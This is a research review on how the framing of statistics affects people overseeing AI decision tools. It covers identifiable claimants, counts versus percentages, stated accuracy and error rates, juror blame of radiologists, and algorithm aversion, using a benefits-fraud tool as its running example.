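Even under the original theory, calculation could help some claimants. Small and colleagues expected careful thought to make people more generous when they feel little sympathy at first. They cite a study by Skitka and colleagues in which participants decided whether people with AIDS deserved subsidised treatment. Liberals who were mentally overloaded gave less help to patients they considered blameworthy, but liberals with time to think helped patients equally whether or not they blamed them. Conservatives gave less help to blameworthy patients in either case. An official who first reacts to a fraud flag with suspicion might likewise treat the claimant more fairly after thinking about how often the flags are wrong.

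### When the person on the screen is a suspect

An official first sees a flagged claimant as a possible fraudster rather than a victim. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, tested whether identification also affects how people treat wrongdoers. Participants in an economic game lost out because of a teammate's unfair behaviour, and could then spend their own money to reduce that teammate's payout. They punished an identified teammate more harshly than an unidentified one, even though they learned nothing meaningful about the person from the identification, and anger accounted for the difference.

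The researchers proposed that identifying someone strengthens whatever feeling people already have towards them. If so, a name beside a fraud flag could make things worse for an honest claimant, because an official who believes the flag would be angrier with a named person than with an anonymous case.

Later studies have often found the reverse, with people treating identified offenders more leniently than unidentified ones. In a 2009 experiment, Baron and Ritov expected participants to punish identified offenders more harshly, but participants were more lenient towards them. *Law and Identifiability* (Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut, 2017) found the same leniency for minor offences such as littering. In a study of sexual harassment by Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, participants judged an identified accused person more favourably. *Punishing Offenders* (Conry-Murray, 2024) notes that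 they judged identified victims, especially women, more negatively.

Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the results depend on who is punishing. Identifying the offender may make victims angrier, but it may lead an uninvolved third party to see the offender as a person with reasons for what they did. Kogut's research offers some support, since participants who took the victim's perspective wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, while those who took no particular side wanted to punish the identified offender less. Blanke and Twardawski designed an experiment about pickpocketing to compare victims and third parties directly.

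Benefits officials have not personally lost anything to fraud, which suggests they would be lenient, but a fraud team that sees itself as defending public money may react more like a victim. Seeing a claimant's name could therefore make officials more lenient in one office and harsher in another.

Identification may also affect blame. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* notes that identifying a victim can reduce help for people whom others hold responsible for their own difficulties. In *Role of just-world beliefs, victim identifiability, and the salience of an alternative*, a pilot with 363 people suggested that identifying a victim changes how strongly a belief in a just world leads people to blame that victim, but an experiment with 1,143 people and several changes to the design did not find this.

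If identification does strengthen existing feelings, the words beside a claimant's name may matter more than the name. The label "suspected fraud" encourages an official to feel anger at the claimant, while "possible system error" encourages concern for the same person.

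## Do counts of people bring harm to mind more than percentages do?

An agency can report the same risk as "20%" or as "20 out of 100 people". Psychologists call the second version a frequency format. In experiments, clinicians and mock jurors have reacted differently to the two versions. The usual explanation is that people can picture 20 patients more easily than a 20% chance. If that is right, counts might remind overseers that an AI's errors happen to people. They could also make an overseer picture someone other than the person affected by the tool's error.

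### Whether to discharge Mr Jones

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence.

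The researchers attributed the difference to counts evoking more frightening images of what a patient might do. Neither group of clinicians was wrong, because a 20% risk alone does not determine whether a hospital should keep someone. The experiment therefore showed that counts made clinicians more cautious, but not that counts made them better at recognising dangerous patients.

One of the paper's surveys went to all 1,487 members of an American association of forensic psychiatrists, who assess patients for the courts. Only 409 (28%) replied, so their answers may not represent the whole profession.

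If counts make people more cautious by bringing frightening images to mind, a graphic description of violence should also make them more cautious. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Communicating violence risk* with 226 clinical psychologists interested in forensic work. They gave the risk as either a count or a percentage, and described the violence either vividly or blandly. Counts and vivid descriptions both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities.

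This only partly confirms the original finding. An effect that appears in one subgroup may be due to chance, though people who deal with violent patients every day plausibly have more frightening images to draw on. If so, a count of fraudsters might affect a fraud investigator more than an official who mostly handles routine claims.

### When the clinicians supply the number

In the discharge experiment, the researchers gave clinicians the risk, and the clinicians made a decision. When clinicians have to estimate the risk themselves, their answers depend heavily on the options printed on the form, which is a separate effect.

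Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, gave 137 forensic clinicians short descriptions of eight patients and asked how likely each was to harm someone within three years. About half chose from a scale of 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The others had several options below 10% and a single option for anything above 40%. The average estimate was 41% on the first scale and 19% on the second. For one patient, the averages were 52% and 27%.

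The clinicians' other judgments barely differed between the two groups. Both groups considered about 33% of the cases dangerous, favoured forcing about 35% into treatment, and ranked the patients in almost the same order. Slovic and Monahan concluded that the clinicians had treated the percentages as points on a rating scale, so that 20% meant little more than "more than 10%". In a similar experiment with 191 young adults, most of them students, the choice of scale affected the estimates even more, and participants given the scale with more small numbers were also somewhat less likely to call a patient dangerous.

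Slovic and colleagues later found that the scale still mattered when clinicians estimated counts instead of probabilities, and when they had been taught to make such estimates. Clinicians also gave lower estimates on average when they answered in counts. But at any given likelihood, they considered a patient riskier, on average, if they had written the estimate as a count ("10 out of 100") rather than a percentage ("10%").

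An agency could run into this problem if it asked officials to estimate how often an AI tool's flags were wrong. The average answer might depend more on the form than on the tool. Asking which of two tools was wrong more often would be safer, since the clinicians' rankings hardly changed.

### Imagining who else would match

In the discharge experiment, counts worked against the person under assessment. In research on DNA evidence, they have worked in the suspect's favour.

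When a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, an expert may tell the jury how often such a match would occur by coincidence. In early research described in Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998), Jonathan Koehler gave mock jurors the same evidence in different words. According to Times Higher Education, 56% thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA when Koehler gave the suspect's chance of matching by coincidence as a percentage, such as 0.1%. Only 10% thought so when he described how many other people would match, such as one in 1,000.

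In that comparison, one group read a percentage about the suspect and the other read a frequency about other people, so both the format and the subject differed. Koehler and Laura Macchi separated these two differences in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004), where they proposed exemplar cuing theory. According to the theory, people give more weight to a rare event when its description helps them imagine instances of it, called exemplars, such as a stranger whose DNA happens to match.

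Koehler and Macchi (2009), in *Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"*, set out two conditions for a DNA match statistic to make jurors think of other people who might match. The description must direct attention to a group of people and not only to the suspect. The group must also be large enough that its size multiplied by the match rate is more than one, so that at least one match in it is likely. Jurors who think of other possible matches will start to doubt that the DNA came from the suspect.

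In their main experiment, the mock jurors read about a murder and a DNA match with a rate of 1 in 100,000. The researchers varied the size of the place where the murderer probably lived and whether the statistic was about the suspect or about people in the town. They also varied whether the rate appeared as 1 in 100,000 or as 0.001%.

| What the statistic describes | Town of 500 people | City of 5,000,000 people |
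|---|---|---|
| The chance that the suspect would match if he were not the source | Jurors imagine nobody else, so the match is convincing | Jurors imagine nobody else, so the match is convincing |
| The share of other people in the town who would match | 0.005 people expected to match, so the match is convincing | 50 people expected to match, so the match is less convincing |

The results fitted these predictions. Writing the rate as a frequency instead of a percentage also made the match somewhat less convincing, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.077). Most of the difference between "0.1%" and "1 in 1,000" in Koehler's earlier work may therefore have come from whether jurors were thinking about the suspect or about other people who could match. In a city of five million, one person in 1,000 means 5,000 possible matches, but a juror who hears only that the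 suspect had a 0.1% chance of matching has no reason to think of those people.

Jurors who considered the size of the city were right to do so. Suppose that, apart from the DNA, everyone in the city of five million is equally likely to be the murderer. The murderer matches, and so do about 50 other people, so the chance that a matching suspect is the murderer is about one in 51, or 2%. In the town of 500, it is more than 99%. Other evidence would change both figures, but a juror who ignored the size of the city could not tell the two cases apart.

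Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, describe a common mistake. People who are told that a random person has a one in a million chance of matching the DNA conclude that there is only a one in a million chance that it came from somebody other than the defendant. This leads them to overlook the more than 300 people who may match in a country as large as the United States. Confusing a false positive rate with a false discovery rate is much the same mistake.

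Koehler and Macchi also found that jurors were more impressed by a match when the rate had a fraction in its numerator, such as 0.1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The two rates are equal, but people can't picture a tenth of a person. An agency that reported "0.3 errors per 100,000 faces" might therefore lose any benefit of using a count.

The jurors' task is more like an overseer's than the clinicians' task is. Like an official with a flagged claim, a juror has evidence against one person and must consider whether it is a mistake. But exemplar cuing theory is about very rare events. Koehler and Macchi's experiments used rates between one in 1,000 and one in a billion, and they suggested that people can already imagine something that happens 1% of the time. The theory is therefore more relevant to the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate of 0.0003% than to the 1% rate in the benefits example.

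### The dispute over lottery tickets

In *Getting scarred and winning lotteries* (2007), Newell, Mitchell and Hayes offered the simpler explanation that frequencies make an event easier to imagine, whatever the size of the group. In three experiments, they asked people whether they would buy a lottery ticket, contact a game show or take part in trials of a vaccine or laser treatment. Some participants read a probability and others a frequency. The researchers also varied the size of the group while keeping the rate the same. For example, one version of the lottery had 50 tickets on sale each day and another had 5,000, but each ticket had a 1% chance of winning in both.

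If people imagine examples whenever the group size multiplied by the rate is greater than one, the number of tickets should have mattered. At a rate of 1%, the product is 0.5 for 50 tickets and 50 for 5,000. Newell and colleagues found little sign that the number of tickets mattered, but they found that using a frequency had strong effects.

Koehler and Macchi replied that the experiments had tested a theory nobody held. They argued that a person deciding whether to buy a ticket thinks about that one ticket, and that their theory did not predict an effect of group size when attention is on a single case. They also considered a 1% chance too high for a proper test. They accepted that frequencies might sometimes help people imagine examples and that the question needed more research. In *Missing the target*, their opponents maintained that the experiments had addressed the core of the theory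 and that the idea of a "target" needed clarifying.

Koehler and Macchi were right that their theory required the target to be a group, and their 2004 paper had said so. But their opponents were also right that the target is hard to identify. The clinicians in the discharge experiment had to decide about one man after reading about 100 patients similar to him, so they might have been thinking about him, the group or both. The same is true of someone who reads an AI's error rate beside a claimant's file.

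The disagreement affects how an error display should be designed. If Newell and colleagues are right, replacing "1%" with "1 in 100" should help by itself. If Koehler and Macchi are right, the display must also direct attention to the people the tool could wrongly flag and show that there are many of them. The sentence "Of 9,900 honest claimants, the tool flagged 99" would satisfy both theories.

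### Large numerators

Denominator neglect may also help explain why counts seem more alarming. *Frequency or total number*, an article about risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic, defines this as paying attention to the numerator of a ratio and neglecting the denominator. It cites a 1994 paper by Denes-Raj and Epstein, who offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean from a bowl. Many preferred a bowl with nine red beans out of 100 to a bowl with one out of ten, even though this lowered their chance of winning.

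A clinician with the same habit would remember the 20 violent patients and forget the 80 others. An overseer might be more troubled by "99 out of 9,900" than by "1 out of 100", although the rate is the same. This seems to conflict with Jenni and Loewenstein's finding that people care more about harm when it affects a larger share of a group. But people could respond to both the count and the share, and weigh neither properly.

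Total counts leave out the denominator. *Frequency or total number* notes that the total number of cases was arguably the most widely used measure during the pandemic. A manager who reads that an AI tool wrongly flagged 99 people cannot tell whether it screened 10,000 claims or ten million. Comparing tools fairly requires a denominator, and using the same one for each tool, such as 10,000 honest claimants, would prevent one from looking worse merely because it had screened more people.

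Showing counts and percentages together also helps readers catch mistakes. The abstract of Newell and colleagues' paper gives "20 out of 2000" as an alternative to "0.01%", but 20 out of 2,000 is 1%. The Times Higher Education article lists 0.01% and one in a billion among the figures Koehler used for what it calls the same evidence, but those are not equivalent either.

### Labels, rates and pictures in court

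Later research on risk reports gives less reason to expect a large effect from choosing a count over a percentage. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* summarises an experiment in which people called for jury service read results from the Static-99R, a tool that estimates how likely a sex offender is to reoffend. Those who saw labels such as "low" or "high" rated high scorers as more dangerous than low scorers. Those who saw reoffending rates, such as "30% reoffended in 5 years", did not distinguish between high and low scorers.

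In *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* (2019), participants who learned only that a defendant was at "medium risk" severely overestimated his likelihood of violence. Among participants who received numbers, adding visual aids or examples of base rates did not change how risky they thought he was. The format also did not affect their decisions about sentencing or release.

In Thompson and Newman's online experiment with 541 people, an expert described how strongly either DNA or a shoeprint linked a defendant to a crime. The expert gave the probability of a coincidental match, a likelihood ratio or a verbal label. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant was the source than if somebody else was. Participants' verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence in every format, but they reflected the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when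 the expert gave the probability of a coincidental match.

One possible reason is that people already have a good idea of how powerful DNA evidence is, and depend more on the expert's wording when the evidence is less familiar. New staff will probably be unfamiliar with an AI fraud tool. Labels helped the jurors in one of these experiments and numbers helped them in another, so an agency would need to test its wording on the people who will use the tool.

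### Counting the people held needlessly

A count draws attention to the people counted. The clinicians who read about 20 violent patients became more reluctant to release Mr Jones. Koehler and Macchi's jurors became more doubtful of the evidence against the suspect when they had innocent people to think about.

The researchers could have described the same risk to Mr Jones's clinicians by counting the patients who would not be violent. If a hospital detained all 100 patients similar to him, 20 would otherwise have been violent and 80 would not. "80 out of 100 would be held needlessly" is as accurate as "20 out of 100 will be violent", but it brings to mind a harmless person locked in a ward. If mental images explain the original result, this wording should lead more clinicians to discharge him. The experiments of 2000 and 2002 compared ways of describing violence and did not test this wording.

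In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) had participants read a statistical estimate of a person's risk of violence and decide whether to commit that person to hospital. Participants generally chose commitment when the estimate was worded as a 26% probability of violence, but generally chose release when the same risk was worded as a 74% probability of no violence. The wording made the most difference when the risk was moderate.

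The experiment supports the idea that decisions depend on which outcome a statistic describes. But it used percentages, and the phrase "no violence" does not refer to the people a hospital would wrongly detain. Counting those people might have a stronger effect because it makes the harm of detention explicit. It might still have a weaker effect than the original count of violent patients, because an attack is easier to picture than months of unnecessary confinement.

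A benefits agency has a similar choice when it describes the 189 claimants flagged in the earlier example. "90 of the 189 flagged claimants are fraudulent" makes an official think of fraud, while "99 of the 189 flagged claimants are honest" brings to mind people who may lose money they are owed. On its own, the first sentence could push officials towards accepting every flag, and the second towards rejecting every flag. Giving both counts with the same denominator would remind officials of both groups.

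## Does quoting an error rate make people question an AI's output less?

The statistics in those experiments mostly described patients or suspects. Researchers have also tested statistics about the decision aid itself, such as "this tool is 87% accurate", which means it is wrong 13% of the time. A high accuracy figure usually makes users follow the AI's advice more often, but a low figure does not reliably make them follow it less. Mock jurors were less likely to blame a doctor for missing something on a scan when they knew the AI's error rate. The figure may have reduced their concern for the patient, or it may have given them relevant information about the case.

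### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, paid people on the website Mechanical Turk to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers made up an equal number of fakes. A simple machine-learning model labelled 87% of the reviews correctly. In each version of the task, 80 people judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

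| What people saw with the review | Reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and shading on the words that mattered most to the model | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The accuracy statement helped mainly because people followed the labels more often. In 100 reviews, the model gets 87 right and 13 wrong. Someone who couldn't tell the right labels from the wrong ones would score 61.9% by following them about 66% of the time, and 74.6% by following them about 83% of the time. At the higher rate, they would reject about 15 correct labels instead of 30, but accept 11 wrong ones instead of 9. Lai and Tan's participants probably did slightly better than someone who couldn't tell the labels apart, since those who read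 the 87% figure followed correct labels significantly more often than incorrect ones.

Lai and Tan also gave some people false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% or 50%. People followed the labels less as the figure fell, but the decline was small. Even those who read that the model was about 50% accurate followed its labels more often than people who read no figure. Half of the original reviews were fake, so a model with 50% accuracy would be no better than tossing a coin.

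Adding the words "correct 5 out of 10 times" made people follow the labels about 10% less often, which removed the increase. This fits the earlier evidence that counts are easier to grasp than percentages. The added words also lowered participants' scores by about 7%, because the model was still right 87% of the time and they ignored more of its good advice.

The 50% figure may have increased reliance just by making the model look more thoroughly tested. Shading randomly chosen words also made people follow the labels more often, although the shading contained no useful information. The participants' reliance was also arguably reasonable, because they scored barely above 50% without help and following advice that was right half the time would hardly have lowered their accuracy. An official who can usually recognise an honest claim by reading the file would lose more by following such advice.

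### When people have already made up their minds

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found a different result for low figures. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether someone on a speed date would want to see the other person again. Participants made their own prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some read that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others read no figure. Every group saw the same model predictions.

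People followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. Figures of 60% and 70% made no clear difference compared with no figure. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer did not change the results, but this is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences.

Perhaps low figures had no effect here because people had already committed to an answer, whereas Lai and Tan's participants saw the label alongside the review. The tasks also differed in other ways, so we cannot determine the reason from these two studies. But in both studies, people who read a poor figure followed the model at least as often as people who read no figure. A manager who publishes a disappointing accuracy figure to make staff more sceptical may therefore see no change.

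Halfway through the speed-dating task, participants saw a screen with their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%. The accuracy figure they had read at the start explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer before this screen, and about 1% after it. In another experiment, with 757 people, an original figure of 90% rather than 60% made no detectable difference once participants had seen the model score 55%. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the original figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and the difference still affected reliance after people had seen the model's actual score. Staff might likewise keep giving some weight to a developer's published figure even when they have better evidence from their own office.

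Yin and colleagues measured only how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer, so their results show that high stated accuracy increases reliance, but not whether it increases over-reliance.

### Explaining the figure

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, started from the observation that people follow accurate systems less than they should. By their account, Yin and colleagues' participants agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they saw no accuracy figure, and only about 80% of the time when they read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju suspected that people did not understand what the percentages meant.

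In one study, 281 people approved or rejected loan applications with advice from a system. One group saw only the advice, another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read both that figure and an analogy for it. The analogies compared the system's accuracy to that of a five-day weather forecast, the effectiveness of a Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

Stating the accuracy did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. The analogies didn't increase reliance either, and people who read them made correct decisions 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who read only the percentage. Several participants said they knew nothing about French trains, and one distrusted the system because they distrusted weather forecasts.

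Across all three groups, participants were right 52% of the time, although they could have scored 70% by always following the system. The researchers concluded that people probably overestimated their own ability. If so, explaining the system's accuracy more clearly will not help much, because people also need to know how accurate they are without it. He and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, so the gap might be smaller in ordinary work.

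### Overall accuracy against confidence in one case

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score differs from case to case. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the speed-dating task to find out whether people use the accuracy figure or the confidence score when they have both.

Confidence scores affected how likely people thought the model was to be right, but did not reliably affect whether they followed it. The model's overall accuracy, both stated at the start and observed later, had a larger effect. This is a problem for anyone hoping that staff will catch individual errors, because participants gave more weight to the figure that was the same for every case. The researchers described the experiment as exploratory, and low-stakes predictions by untrained people may not be a good guide to how officials behave.

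### Quoting false alarms instead of accuracy

These experiments quoted the model's accuracy, but *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) quoted an error rate. The researchers recruited 70 people at a Canadian university to look for naval mines in sonar images, helped by a detector that drew a box around anything it identified as a mine. Half of the images contained a mine, and the researchers used two settings for the detector.

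| Results per 100 images | Low false alarm setting | High false alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found | 39 | 45 |
| Mines missed | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Total errors | 17 | 17 |

Half of the participants read the detector's false alarm rate before they started. They reported trusting the detector more than the other half did, and they trusted it about equally whether it was set to the higher or lower false alarm rate. The briefing also explained that the setting would affect how many mines the detector found, which may be why the higher rate did not reduce their trust.

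According to the briefing, false alarms would occur in 12% or 24% of trials, but those were percentages of the images without a mine. Across all trials, the rates were 6% and 12%. The participants therefore trusted the detector more after reading a figure that was twice its actual false alarm rate.

Knowing the rate did help people report mines more consistently. People who did not know it reported mines more readily when the detector raised more false alarms. But those who knew the rate were no better at telling a mine from an empty patch of seabed.

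The reviews, loans and sonar images were all split roughly equally between the two possible answers, so a tool's overall accuracy was a fair guide to how much to trust its answers. The benefits tool in the earlier example is 98.91% accurate, but more than half of the people it flags are honest. If officials respond to high accuracy figures as these participants did, quoting the tool's accuracy would encourage them to accept its flags, even though most are wrong.

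### Advice from language models

People increasingly get advice from chatbots, which can argue for a wrong answer, not just display it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the earlier conversations.

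When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow the helpful assistant more often than the unhelpful one (67% of the time compared with 21%). Without that feedback, they could not tell which assistant was reliable. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time, and the researchers treated the two as equally persuasive.

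An official who refuses a payment may never learn whether the claimant was honest, so a published error rate could be the only warning the official gets. Jones and colleagues did not test whether such a warning would work, and they write that no study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied the AI's stated or observed accuracy. They also found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare hint did, so a number on the screen might influence someone talking to a chatbot less than it influenced Lai and Tan's participants.

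General warnings are a common alternative to figures. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images with an AI's help. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words the AI was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some versions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. The benefits officials in the earlier example also relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately, when a warning led them to reject every flag.

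### Blaming a radiologist

Error rates can also influence people who judge a mistake after it has harmed someone. In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment in NEJM AI in which 1,334 people acted as jurors. Each juror read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a patient's brain or a cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Some also read that an AI had examined the same scan, and some of those read one of the AI's error rates. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the following shares of jurors who sided with the patient:

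| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and has a false omission rate of 1% | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and has a false discovery rate of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, jurors were harsher on a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI than on one who worked without AI. That difference disappeared when jurors learned that half of the AI's alerts were false. When the AI also missed the bleed, its mistake did not make jurors significantly more lenient toward the radiologist unless they also read the 1% figure.

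The error rates had smaller effects in the cancer case, where they reduced the share of jurors who sided with the patient by about six or seven percentage points. If the five groups were of similar size, each had about 136 people, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggested that jurors may have seen the two conditions or their consequences differently. The evidence that error rates affect blame therefore comes mainly from one patient's story.

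### Less concern for the patient, or better evidence?

Jurors may have assigned less blame because the statistic made them care less about the patient. A juror who reads that half of an AI's alerts are false may see mistakes as a normal part of medicine, and the injured person as one of the inevitable bad outcomes. The similar experiment in which donors gave less to Rokia when they also read statistics gives little reason to expect the same of jurors, because that effect now has little support.

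The researchers suggested that error rates remind jurors that mistakes happen, and that thinking about an AI's errors may make people more willing to excuse a radiologist's. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says that people often think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". That belief could explain why jurors were so hard on a radiologist who disagreed with the AI. It does not easily explain why the AI's agreement barely helped the radiologist when both missed the bleed, because jurors who thought the AI was perfect should have regarded that agreement as an excellent defence.

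Alternatively, jurors may have used the error rates as evidence of whether the radiologist met the duty of care. Jurors in a later study by the same team read that this duty means using the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). A radiologist can meet it and still be wrong, so how hard the bleed was to see is clearly relevant. If half of the AI's alerts are false, dismissing one is less obviously careless. If the AI is rarely wrong when it clears a scan, a bleed that it missed was probably hard to see.

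The brain bleed results fit this explanation quite well. Jurors treated an alert that was wrong half the time much as if there had been no alert, and were most lenient when a seemingly reliable AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist. The error rates may have corrected an existing bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it. Learning that an AI found the bleed could affect jurors similarly.

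However, both figures support the radiologist less than they appear to. A false discovery rate of 50% means that half of flagged scans show a real bleed, which is surely a much higher share than among all scans. The alert was therefore a good reason to look again, and a juror could reasonably hold the figure against a radiologist who dismissed the alert.

Jurors would need to know what share of all bleeds the AI finds, which they cannot get from the false omission rate of 1% or the other error rate. Suppose an AI with both of these error rates flags 100 of 1,000 scans. It finds 50 bleeds and misses nine, so a bleed that it misses is probably unusual. If it flags only 10 of the 1,000 scans, it finds five bleeds and misses about 10. Missing a bleed would then be typical of the AI, and would be little evidence of how hard that bleed was to see.

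The evidence explanation is more likely, but the verdicts don't show which of the two explanations is correct, because both error rates happened to favour the radiologist.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving jurors figures that should not help the radiologist, and asking some jurors about compensation instead of fault.

| What jurors read or decide | If they use the figure as evidence | If any error rate reduces concern for the patient |
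|---|---|---|
| The AI found the bleed, and only 1% of its alerts are false | At least as many side with the patient as with no figure | Fewer side with the patient |
| The error rate belongs to an unrelated AI that reads knee X-rays | No change | Fewer side with the patient |
| How much a fund should pay the patient, whoever was at fault | No change | Smaller payments |

The question about compensation would also test the researchers' explanation. Jurors who have come to see mistakes as normal might excuse the radiologist but still want the patient to receive the full amount.

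### How blame affects the next decision

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the team's 2026 follow-up. Nearly 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then face unnecessary tests and worry.

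Benefits officials could face similar pressure to accept a fraud flag. An official who clears a fraudulent claimant despite a flag has ignored a correct warning, much like the radiologist. Knowing that 52.4% of flagged claimants are honest would probably make the decision to clear the claimant easier to defend. The same figure should make it harder to defend refusing an honest claimant's payment because of the flag alone. That refusal might look reasonable if the agency instead quoted the tool's false positive rate of 1%.

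## What happens when people are shown an AI's past mistakes?

Staff can learn from an accuracy figure how often a tool is wrong, but not what its mistakes look like. An agency could instead show them real examples, such as the files of honest claimants whom the tool flagged last year. Staff might then read the next flagged file more carefully, or they might give up on a tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Examples may be more useful when someone sorts them into groups and describes what each group has in common, but the evidence for this comes mostly from small experiments with old AI models.

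### Betting against a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They forecast how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates, using details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Each participant then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

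Before choosing, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Others saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The researchers also ran a similar experiment online with 1,036 people, who guessed how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, report how many people in each group chose the model.

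| What people saw first | Chose the model for students | Chose the model for airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Most people who had not seen the model at work chose it, but most who had seen it relied on their own judgment instead. They lost money because the model was more accurate in both experiments. Its student forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own forecasts. Its airline rankings were off by about four places, compared with eight for the participants' rankings.

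Across the paper's five experiments, 83% of participants who saw both the model's and the person's forecasts saw the model do better. In the large airline experiment, these participants estimated the model's average error at 6.5 places and their own at 8.3, but 58% still bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors clearly lowered confidence in the person in only one.

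Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. People in the airline experiment who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only about six correctly. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected 15. Seeing examples therefore made people's expectations more accurate but led them to a worse choice. An agency that tested its staff only on how often the tool is right could wrongly conclude that such training had worked.

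The participants had some reason to be disappointed in the model. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would give an average error of about 25 percentiles, so the model's average error of 23 was not impressive. But the participants' own forecasts were even worse, so they were wrong to prefer them.

These participants had to commit to one forecaster in advance, whereas an official with a decision aid can accept one flag and reject the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, so staff may tolerate a tool's mistakes better if they keep the final decision. But participants in the original experiments saw ordinary runs of forecasts, both good and bad. A training session made up entirely of wrongly flagged claimants could put staff off more than those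 mixed runs did.

### Does everyone react this way?

The size of the effect varies. Seeing the model at work reduced the share of people who chose it by about 40 percentage points in the student experiment and about 14 in the large airline experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline experiment to repeat a smaller one, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 study by Prahl and Van Swol as further evidence that people rely less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err.

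In an investment experiment described in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, about as many participants preferred algorithms as were averse to them. Participants who expected less of algorithmic fund managers gave more weight to those managers' errors. The same example of a wrongly flagged claimant might therefore lead one official to ignore the tool but have little effect on another.

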